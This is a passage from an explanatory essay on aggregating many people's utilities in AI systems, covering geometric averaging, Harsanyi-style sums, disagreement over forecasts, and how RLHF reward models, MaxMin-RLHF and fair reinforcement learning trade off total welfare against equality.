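| Coin decides who gets 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Sure 4 for each | 16 | 16 |
| Coin gives both 10 or both nothing | 25 | 50 |
| Sure 7 for each | 49 | 49 |

If the machine multiplies the two people's expected utilities, it chooses the coin over a sure 4, as both people would. This satisfies ex ante Pareto but violates independence. If it instead multiplies their utilities within each outcome, the coin scores 0 because one person always has 0, so the machine chooses the sure 4. The machine then still maximizes expected utility, but it violates ex ante Pareto.

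The last two rows show that the second method can also make the machine favor risky options. A coin flip that gives both people 10 or both nothing has an average product of 50, while a sure 7 for each has a product of 49. The machine therefore chooses the coin flip, although it gives each person only 5 on average. Taking the square root of each product before averaging solves this, because the coin flip then scores 5 and the sure option 7. This rule is Fleurbaey's expected equally-distributed equivalent, calculated with the geometric mean.

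### The case for geometric averaging

Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, argues for multiplying expected utilities as a way to reconcile two moral views. The utilitarian maximizes average expected utility, and the egalitarian maximizes the expected utility of whoever has least. Either view can devote nearly everything to one recipient. The utilitarian favors Cookie Monster, who gets an enormous amount of utility from each cookie, while the egalitarian favors Oscar the Grouch, whose utility barely rises above zero whatever anyone does. Both views need a scale for comparing people's utilities, and Garrabrant had no independent way to choose one.

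He solves this by choosing the scale on which the two views agree. Suppose Ann and Bob have three options, and the machine can also hold lotteries among them.

| | Utilities of Ann, Bob | Total | After rescaling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's favorite | 10, 0 | 10 | 1.67, 0 | 1.67 |
| Bob's favorite | 0, 2 | 2 | 0, 1.33 | 1.33 |
| A compromise | 6, 1.5 | 7.5 | 1, 1 | 2 |

On the original scale, the utilitarian picks Ann's favorite. The egalitarian picks a lottery that gives each person an expected utility of about 1.85, with a 69 per cent chance of Bob's favorite and a 31 per cent chance of the compromise. The compromise has the largest product of the two utilities, 9. If we divide Ann's utilities by 6 and Bob's by 1.5, the compromise gives each of them 1 and has both the highest total and the highest minimum.

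The method works whenever some option gives everyone more than zero. Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant multiplies every product by the same constant, so rescaling can't change which option has the largest product. We can therefore rescale until everyone gets 1 from that option. Near 1, a small change in one person's utility changes the product by about the same amount. If another option had an average above 1, giving it a small probability would raise the product, but the product is already as large as possible. So no option has an average above 1, and none can raise one person above 1 without pushing another below it.

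The argument is elegant, but it derives the utility scale from the best option, rather than using a scale fixed beforehand to find that option. In the table, Bob's utilities have four times the weight of Ann's. Without the compromise, the best option would be a fair lottery between Ann's favorite and Bob's, with expected utilities of 5 for Ann and 1 for Bob, and Bob's weight would be five times Ann's. The weights therefore depend on which options are available, whereas Harsanyi's planner keeps them fixed. Defenders of geometric averaging accept this loss of independence because they think a rational agent may keep a fair agreement even after learning who gained from it.

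The product also depends heavily on where each person's scale starts. Garrabrant suggests starting from a default world that the machine could achieve, but he leaves that world undefined. If Bob has 0, the product is 0 no matter how much Ann gets, so 0.1 for each of them scores higher than 10 for Ann and 0 for Bob. With negative utilities, the product can rise when two people both become worse off.

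*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* objects that maximizing the product can miss options that are better for everyone. Suppose 100 tokens are each worth $1 to Alice and $10 to Bob. If the machine can only divide the tokens, and each person's utility is proportional to money, maximizing the product gives each of them 50, worth $50 to Alice and $500 to Bob. They would both do better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice $300. The machine can find this deal only if its designers include payments among the options. The formula isn't at fault, but because it ignores the scale of each person's utility, it doesn't reflect that the tokens are worth more to Bob.

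A commenter on Garrabrant's post objected that utilitarians usually care about welfare, whereas Garrabrant's version of utilitarianism aims to satisfy goals. The objection applies to Mennen too. If 99.99 per cent of agents wanted paperclips, the commenter argued, few utilitarians would feel obliged to make paperclips, except for strategic reasons. The commenter thought there might be a reason to give those agents paperclips if they had bargaining power, but not if they were locked in a box.

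The proposal remains informal. In December 2025, the post *unpacking geometric rationality* rebuilt it from smaller parts because its author found Garrabrant's explanation hard to follow. The post also invited readers to correct mistakes.

### When people make different forecasts

So far everyone has agreed about the probabilities. Suppose instead that Ann is 80 per cent sure next year will be wet, and Bob is 80 per cent sure it will be dry. The machine can give each of them 6 for certain, or adopt a plan that gives 10 to Ann if the year is wet or to Bob if it is dry, and nothing to the other. Ann and Bob each expect 8 from the plan, so both prefer it.

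Mongin identified this as spurious unanimity. The two people's forecasts contradict each other, and no single forecast would make the plan attractive to both, because their expected utilities from it would add up to 10 and each needs more than 6. A machine that adds utilities using one forecast of its own gives the plan 10 and the sure option 12. So even without an equality term, the machine chooses the option that both people oppose. If we excuse that choice because one of them must be badly mistaken, we can no longer reject an equality term merely because it sometimes leads to a choice that everyone opposes.

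In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider a machine whose policy can't be changed to look better to one person without looking worse to another, when each person judges by their own beliefs. They find that the machine must evaluate each person's utility using that person's beliefs, and must shift weight over time toward people whose beliefs better predict what it observes. A later version of the work, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, presents this result as a generalization of Harsanyi's theorem.

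In our example, suppose the machine will divide 100 units once it knows the weather, that both people have u = √x, and that their weights start out equal. Ann gave a wet year a probability of 0.8 and Bob gave it 0.2. If the year is wet, their weights are in the ratio 4:1, and the machine maximizes 4√x + √y. It gives Ann about 94 units and Bob about 6. If the year is dry, it does the reverse. Each person expects a utility of about 8.2 from this policy, compared with 7.1 from an equal split, so both would accept it.

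If a second, independent event on which they disagreed as strongly also went Ann's way, the ratio would be 16:1 and she would get 99.6 of the next 100 units. The two people start with equal weights and identical, risk-averse utilities, but they end up very unequal because they bet on their beliefs. Someone who values equality in results has a reason to refuse the bet on their behalf, and so does someone who thinks Bob was badly informed.

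Coherent extrapolated volition may reduce the problem, since people who "knew more" would presumably disagree less. But shared evidence makes people agree only if their starting assumptions are similar enough. One commenter in Mennen's thread was unsure whether they are, and said it might depend on what a "prior", or starting belief, really is. The disagreement also affects variance scaling, because we can't calculate anyone's variance without choosing probabilities for the outcomes.

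Mennen's defenders can repair the argument with the published version of *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024), which applies the Pareto principle only to uncertainty about which everyone nearly agrees. Ann and Bob may disagree about the weather, but both would say there is about a 50% chance that a distant decimal digit of next year's rainfall is odd. Contradictory forecasts can't produce unanimity about such gambles, and this unanimity is enough to restore a weighted sum of utilities. The argument against an equality term therefore survives disagreement about facts, but only for gambles of this kind.

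### Bargains, minimums and parliaments

A bargain may require something that no single utility function delivers. Wei Dai's paperclip and staple agents would agree to a fair lottery, but no weighted sum of their utilities ranks that lottery strictly first. Nash's product of gains does. If each agent would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight, maximizing the product gives each a 50 per cent chance under the lottery. If the paperclip agent is stronger and would have a 60 per cent chance of winning, against 10 per cent for the other, it gets a 75 per cent chance under the lottery. A bargain equalizes gains relative to what each agent would have if talks failed, so it preserves any existing inequality of power. Bargaining is therefore a good way to persuade the strong not to sabotage the project, but it does little to help the weak.

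Wei Dai's requirement that nobody be worse off in expectation than they would be without the machine is a guaranteed minimum of this sort. One commenter objected that freeing a slave makes the kidnapper worse off, so the guarantee would protect slavery. Another expected that the machine would leave nobody worse off in practice, but would not build in the guarantee because it would make the machine's behavior depend too much on the status quo. The same commenter suggested that some people could lose as long as nobody could predict who. Wei Dai replied that this must be impossible to predict even for people who knew every detail of the design.

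A designer could instead set the minimum by need, but must still say whether it applies to expectations or results. In the two-person example, if each person must *expect* at least 3, the machine can toss the coin for 10, because each expects 5. But it can't give the 10 to Ann or Bob outright, so it ranks a lottery above both of its results, which violates independence. If each person must *end up with* at least 3, the machine can't toss the coin, even though both people want it to. It would also have to choose a sure 4 for each over 10 for each if the second option carried a one-in-a-billion chance that either would get 2. This violates the axiom that a small enough chance of something worse can't reverse a preference.

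Another option is a parliament, in which delegates for each person, or for each moral theory that might be true, bargain over what the machine does. When a commenter asked whether the parliament's choices would reduce to maximizing a weighted sum, Mennen guessed that they would violate his first axiom. The parliament might even choose differently when offered the same two options twice. Its advantage is that the designers don't need anyone's utility function, only delegates who can make decisions.

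If the delegates never pass up an option that would benefit everyone, some set of weights will fit whatever they choose, apart from coin tosses. But a commenter in the thread compared calling this a weighted sum to calling every computation whose answer is an integer above 1 a multiplication of primes. The weights describe a bargain the delegates have already made. The designers would influence how equal that bargain is by deciding how many delegates each person gets and what the machine does if the delegates fail to agree.

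## Machine-learning systems that serve many people

Developers who train a chatbot on many people's judgements combine those people's preferences, even if they never choose a rule for doing so. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score called a reward. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high expected rewards, while penalising it for drifting too far from the original model.

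The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts how often raters will prefer one answer to another from the gap between the two answers' rewards. If the gap is 0, the formula predicts that raters will pick each answer half the time. If it is 1, they should pick the higher-reward answer 73 per cent of the time, and if it is 2, 88 per cent. The same set of rewards is fitted to all raters, so it has to be a compromise between those who disagree.

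### One reward for people who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the rewards then rank answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. Training adjusts the rewards until each answer's average predicted win rate matches its Borda count. A higher reward means a higher predicted win rate, so the two rankings agree. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

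Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although most people prefer A. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers, and that its critics think it rewards blandness. The Borda ranking also depends on which answers are compared. Without C, A would win. If C is only a paraphrase of B, then a paraphrase has decided the result, and language models produce many paraphrases. Developers often replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the rewards. A then wins, because a majority prefers it to B and to C.

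Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count also equals the average, across people, of an answer's position in each person's own ranking. In the example, each person's best answer counts as 1, their middle one as ½ and their worst as 0, which gives the same 60, 70 and 20 per cent. Reward learning therefore puts everyone's utilities on a common scale before adding them, but it discards information about how much they care.

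Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, and the other 20 per cent gain 10. The average gain is 1.2 units, so a planner who adds utilities would include the information, and one who gives priority to the poor would have even more reason to. The reward model gives a higher score to leaving it out, because four users in five prefer that. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that the opposite error, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences, could be dangerous.

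Provably, no method that sees only anonymous comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, however much data it has. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that developers typically don't record which rater made which choice, so they may know only one choice per person. The missing identities matter even more to an egalitarian, because if 70 per cent of raters get the answer they prefer on each of ten topics, such data can't show whether the same 30 per cent lose every time.

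### How far the average can fall

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility this loses. It models each person as having a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer, and assumes that people pick the better of two answers more reliably when the gap in utility is larger. A parameter β sets how reliable they are. With β = 10, a person picks the better answer 73 per cent of the time if it is better by 0.1, and almost always if it is better by 1. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

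Some distortion is unavoidable because people's choices hardly become more reliable once the difference in utility between two answers is large. In the construction from their proof, let β be 10, and suppose that about 4.8 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other. Everybody else gets 0.01 from each of the other answers and nothing from A. The few people who want A choose it almost every time, while the rest choose against it only slightly more often than not. These effects cancel out, so every comparison between two answers splits evenly. A method that uses one comparison per person therefore can't identify A as the best answer, even though its average utility is 0.048, about five times the others' average of 0.0095.

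Gölz and colleagues find that an alternative to RLHF, *Nash learning from human feedback*, guarantees the lowest distortion possible with such data, about 5 when β is 10. This method looks for a lottery over answers such that raters would not, on average, prefer any other lottery to it. Despite its name, it doesn't multiply people's utilities. As β grows, RLHF's worst-case distortion becomes at least about twice that of Nash learning. If the chatbot must also stay close to the original model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

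These are worst cases, and ordinary ones may be much better. *Optimal Voting* (2026) reviews results showing that Borda count maximizes total utility in the limit when people's utilities are independent and spread evenly over a range. Borda count adds up the points each option gets from each voter's ranking, and the paper also reports that no rule of this type maximizes the utility of whoever is worst off.

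A guarantee about the average doesn't protect particular groups either. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (October 2026) notes that Nash learning chooses its lottery for the whole population, so a subgroup can do far worse than the guarantee. Training a separate lottery for each pattern of overlap among K groups could require 2ᴷ lotteries, so the paper looks for a method that covers several overlapping groups at once.

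### Training for whoever does worst

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built an explicit concern for distribution into RLHF. Their method, *MaxMin-RLHF*, chooses the policy π (the chatbot's way of answering) that maximizes

min[R₁(π), R₂(π), …, Rₙ(π)] − penalty for drifting from the original model

where R₁(π) is the first group's expected reward, and so on. The method first has to discover the groups. It assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best explains that rater's choices, refits the models and repeats. It then finds the group with the lowest expected reward, trains the chatbot a little for that group, and checks again.

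In the main experiment, GPT-4 played raters from pairs of groups with different tastes, and the researchers trained Tulu2-7B, a small language model, using their ratings. The baseline was ordinary RLHF with one reward model for the pooled ratings, in which one group outnumbered the other by varying amounts. GPT-4 then judged, from each group's point of view, how often the trained model's answers to 50 prompts were better than the original model's.

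| Training method | Pair 1: larger, smaller group | Pair 2: larger, smaller group | Pair 3: larger, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| One reward, 2 to 1 | 57.8%, 44.0% | 55.6%, 51.7% | 55.6%, 48.9% |
| One reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

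When one group outnumbered the other by 10 to 1, ordinary RLHF gave the smaller group worse answers than the original model did. MaxMin-RLHF raised that group's win rate by 10 to 15 points. The larger group lost at most about 1 point compared with its best baseline result.

The loss was suspiciously small. MaxMin-RLHF beat ordinary RLHF for both groups in every pair, even when the groups were equal in size. But a system that really maximized the average of the two groups' rewards would do at least as well on that average as one that maximized the minimum, so much of the gain probably comes from learning two reward models instead of one. In a separate test, the single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices correctly only 42 per cent of the time when the group ratio was 10 to 1, which is worse than guessing. Testing the equality term itself would require a baseline that learns both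 groups' rewards and adds them. The sample is also small. If each win rate comes from about 50 comparisons, chance alone could easily move it by 7 points.

Maximizing the minimum also requires a common zero for the groups' rewards. Suppose answer X gives two groups rewards of 1 and 3, while answer Y gives them 3 and 2. Y has the higher minimum and the higher total. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between rewards, so we can add 5 to all the first group's rewards without changing any predicted choice. X then gives 6 and 3, and Y gives 8 and 2. X now has the higher minimum, although Y still has the higher total.

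*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that this problem is general. A weighted sum, with or without a constant, is the only way of combining people's rewards that always recommends the same policy for every set of rewards consistent with the data. This resembles Harsanyi's conclusion, but it follows from a lack of information rather than from respect for unanimity. A designer can still include an equality term if she decides what counts as zero for each group, for example by measuring gains relative to the original model's answers.

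Later methods soften the rule. *APPA*, from April 2026, gives more weight to groups that have been badly served and returns to a plain average once a fairness index reaches 0.99. The index measures only how similar the groups' rewards are, so a chatbot that served everyone equally badly would also get a perfect score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a remedy that doesn't require groups. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of one reward. They trained it on a dataset in which half of the comparisons were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, and it matched raters' judgments of helpfulness 68.2 per cent of the time. Scoring each answer by a value near the bottom of its range reduced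 these figures to 13.4 and 66.2 per cent in the best version.

Although this scoring is called risk-averse, the range comes from disagreement between judgements, not from uncertainty about what an answer will lead to. If the judgements belonged to people with different interests, an answer that delighted nearly everyone but badly harmed a few would get a low score because of those few. The same calculation would then amount to an aversion to inequality between people.

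### Gini weights and products

Researchers who train agents to act over many steps often use a generalized Gini function, the rule mentioned earlier that gives more weight to people lower in the ranking. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adopted the function because it treats similar users alike and favors both gains that leave nobody worse off and transfers from the better off to the worse off.

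If all the weight goes to the worst-off person, the Gini function becomes the max-min rule. If each person's weight is far larger than that of the next worst-off person, it approaches *leximin*, which maximizes the worst-off person's result and breaks ties by the second worst-off person's result, then the third's, and so on. According to *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022), earlier work on fairness between several agents had mostly used the max-min rule and Gini functions.

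A designer doesn't have to choose exact weights in advance. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024) look for policies that no other policy dominates. To compare two policies, we add up people's results from the worst off upward. One policy dominates another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher. Results of 4 and 6 have running totals of 4 and 10, so they dominate results of 1 and 9, which have totals of 1 and 10. The test doesn't rank the two options in the two-person example, because 4 and 4 gives totals of 4 and 8, while 10 and 0 gives 0 and 10. Michailidis and colleagues used the method to plan transport in Xi'an and Amsterdam and found that it outperformed common methods, particularly when there were many objectives.

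Other systems multiply people's expected rewards together. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls a policy "fairness-optimal" if it maximizes the product of everyone's expected returns (a person's *return* is the total reward they get over a whole run). Under this policy, a couple who want to go out together but disagree about football and opera would spend half the time at each.

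*FAIRFORMER* (2026) gives some idea of how much total utility can be lost when goods are divided fairly. It trained neural networks to allocate goods that can't be split. The resulting allocations reached about 96.7 per cent of the best possible Nash welfare, which is based on the product of people's utilities, and about 95.7 per cent of the best possible total utility. Part of the roughly 4 per cent loss in total utility came from imperfect learning, since the networks also fell short of the best Nash welfare. A standard procedure that only limits how much people envy each other's shares did far worse in some cases, falling to 39 per cent of the best Nash welfare and 51 per cent of the best total.

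### Expected returns or realized returns

An agent whose utility function contains an equality term can apply that function to people's expected returns or to the returns they actually get. The first option maximizes the *scalarized expected return*, which corresponds to ex ante egalitarianism, and the second maximizes the *expected scalarized return*, which corresponds to ex post egalitarianism. *It's a matter of timescale* (August 2026) discusses both and adds a third, which applies the function to the rewards at each step and sums the results.

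Suppose a robot has ten steps in which to help Ann and Bob. At each step it can give one of them 1 unit or both of them 0.4. The table lists the scores of three policies, where a score is the total minus half the gap between Ann and Bob.

| Policy | Ann's and Bob's returns | Score of expected returns | Expected score of realized returns | Sum of each step's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin once and help only the winner | 10, 0 or 0, 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
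| Take turns | 5, 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Help both at every step | 4, 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A robot that evaluates expected returns ranks taking turns and giving everything to the winner of one coin toss equally. If it evaluates realized returns, it takes turns. If it scores each step separately, it helps both people at every step, although taking turns would leave each of them better off. To take turns, it has to remember whom it helped last, and *It's a matter of timescale* notes that these criteria generally require both memory and randomness.

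*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) described a policy that has higher expected returns for every objective yet scores zero in every run. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most work on single agents scores expected returns.

Researchers who study fairness disagree about whether to apply the welfare function to realized or expected returns. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) maximizes the expected welfare of realized returns. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this can't guarantee fairness because the welfare function is not linear, and that we must apply the function to expected returns instead. Nonlinearity explains why the two methods give different results, but not which one is fair, and applying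 the function to expected returns gives the winner-takes-all coin a perfect score. The choice depends on whether one wants fair chances or fair results, which is also what ex ante and ex post egalitarians disagree about.

Repetition can make the methods' results more similar. If Ann and Bob go through hundreds of runs with a new toss each time, their total returns will be nearly equal, and expected returns are a good guide to what they get. Repetition doesn't help if each run involves different people. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) makes a similar point about a treatment plan that trades a cure against side effects, where each patient cares about their own result and not the average.

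Whether an agent must balance people's expected utilities or their utilities in every run also affects its decisions. *Fair Prophets* (September 2026) studies an allocator that must divide a limited budget as it learns what each person would gain. If it must balance only expected utilities, bad luck in one run can cancel out good luck in another. If it must balance every run, it also has to track how much budget remains when later people's gains become known. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) compares the same two methods for placing a public facility, using either the largest expected cost to any person or the expected value of the largest cost.

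### Do learned rewards include attitudes to risk?

Mennen's argument relies on utilities derived from choices among gambles, but a reward model usually learns from choices between two answers that the rater has already read.

According to *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), a reward function expresses someone's preferences over lotteries only if she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected total reward is higher. Ordinary RLHF doesn't test this. Suppose Ann picks answer A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C just as often. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives A, B and C equally spaced rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If these were vNM utilities, she would be indifferent between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C. But nobody has asked her about that choice, and she may be cautious, with vNM utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.

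A chatbot faces such gambles all the time because it usually draws its answers at random. Suppose it can either always give B, or give A 60 per cent of the time and C otherwise. The expected reward is 1 for B and 1.2 for the gamble, so it chooses the gamble. But Ann's expected utility is 0.8 for B and 0.6 for the gamble. If Bob's rewards and utilities are the same as hers, a chatbot that adds their learned rewards, with no equality term, makes a choice that both of them oppose.

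If a reward model misses people's caution about risk, a designer could correct for this by using a curve to convert rewards of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 0.8 and 1 before adding them. The curve would only restore that caution, though it would look like an equality term.

The gaps between rewards may not measure how much people care. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes one interpretation in which each answer has a fixed utility and raters disagree because each has their own bias. The size of a gap then depends on how widely those biases vary. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (July 2026) proves that, without further assumptions, many combinations of reward, attention and habit are consistent with the same choices. For example, if a rater picks familiar formats by default, the model learns to reward them.

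*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers two chatbots, one better at the first of two prompts and the other better at the second. Two people may agree about which answer to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. If raters only say which answer they prefer, both people give identical data, so no training method can choose the right chatbot for each of them. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* concludes that alignment needs feedback about how much better one answer is than another.

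Such feedback still wouldn't reveal attitudes to risk, as the earlier example of lives rated 4, 6 and 8 shows. To learn those, we would have to ask about gambles. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) covers how to estimate vNM utility from pairwise choices when people sometimes contradict themselves. Developers could ask raters similar questions about chatbots, such as whether they would prefer a reliably decent answer or an even chance of an excellent or a useless one. The standard RLHF procedure that Halpern and colleagues describe doesn't include such questions.

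### How language models divide and gamble

When people ask a language model to divide resources without giving it a formula, the result depends on the model's own tendencies. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had language models allocate resources and measured the return and evenness of their allocations. When the researchers limited answers to one sentence, the allocations became less even and produced higher returns, with DeepSeek-V3's fairness score falling from 0.59 to 0.45. A limit on length has nothing to do with ethics, so these models don't seem to give equality a consistent weight.

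Their attitudes to risk are just as hard to establish. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, from October 2026, offered nine models choices between a gamble and a sure amount. When both had the same expected value, most of the models gambled on 11 to 38 per cent of trials, which is risk aversion in the sense used here. GPT-4o-mini gambled on 57 per cent of such trials, and on 54 per cent of those where the gamble had the lower expected value. Unlike many people, the models gave losses little or no more weight than equal gains. Some of the models tested, including GPT-4o-mini, are well behind current ones.

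*Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how much models valued various outcomes and lotteries over them. In larger models, the value of a lottery was closer to the average value of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. This is some evidence that Mennen's first axiom might describe advanced AI systems better than it describes people. However, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026) found that models' economic choices change with how the options are presented. A single utility function can't explain choices that depend on presentation alone.

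Even a model with consistent attitudes to risk could be a poor judge for other people. In Mennen's argument, the caution that justifies sharing money equally has to come from the people affected. A model trained to be cautious adds its own preference when it divides money among people who are willing to take risks. If the people are cautious and the model is bold, it takes risks for them that they would all refuse.
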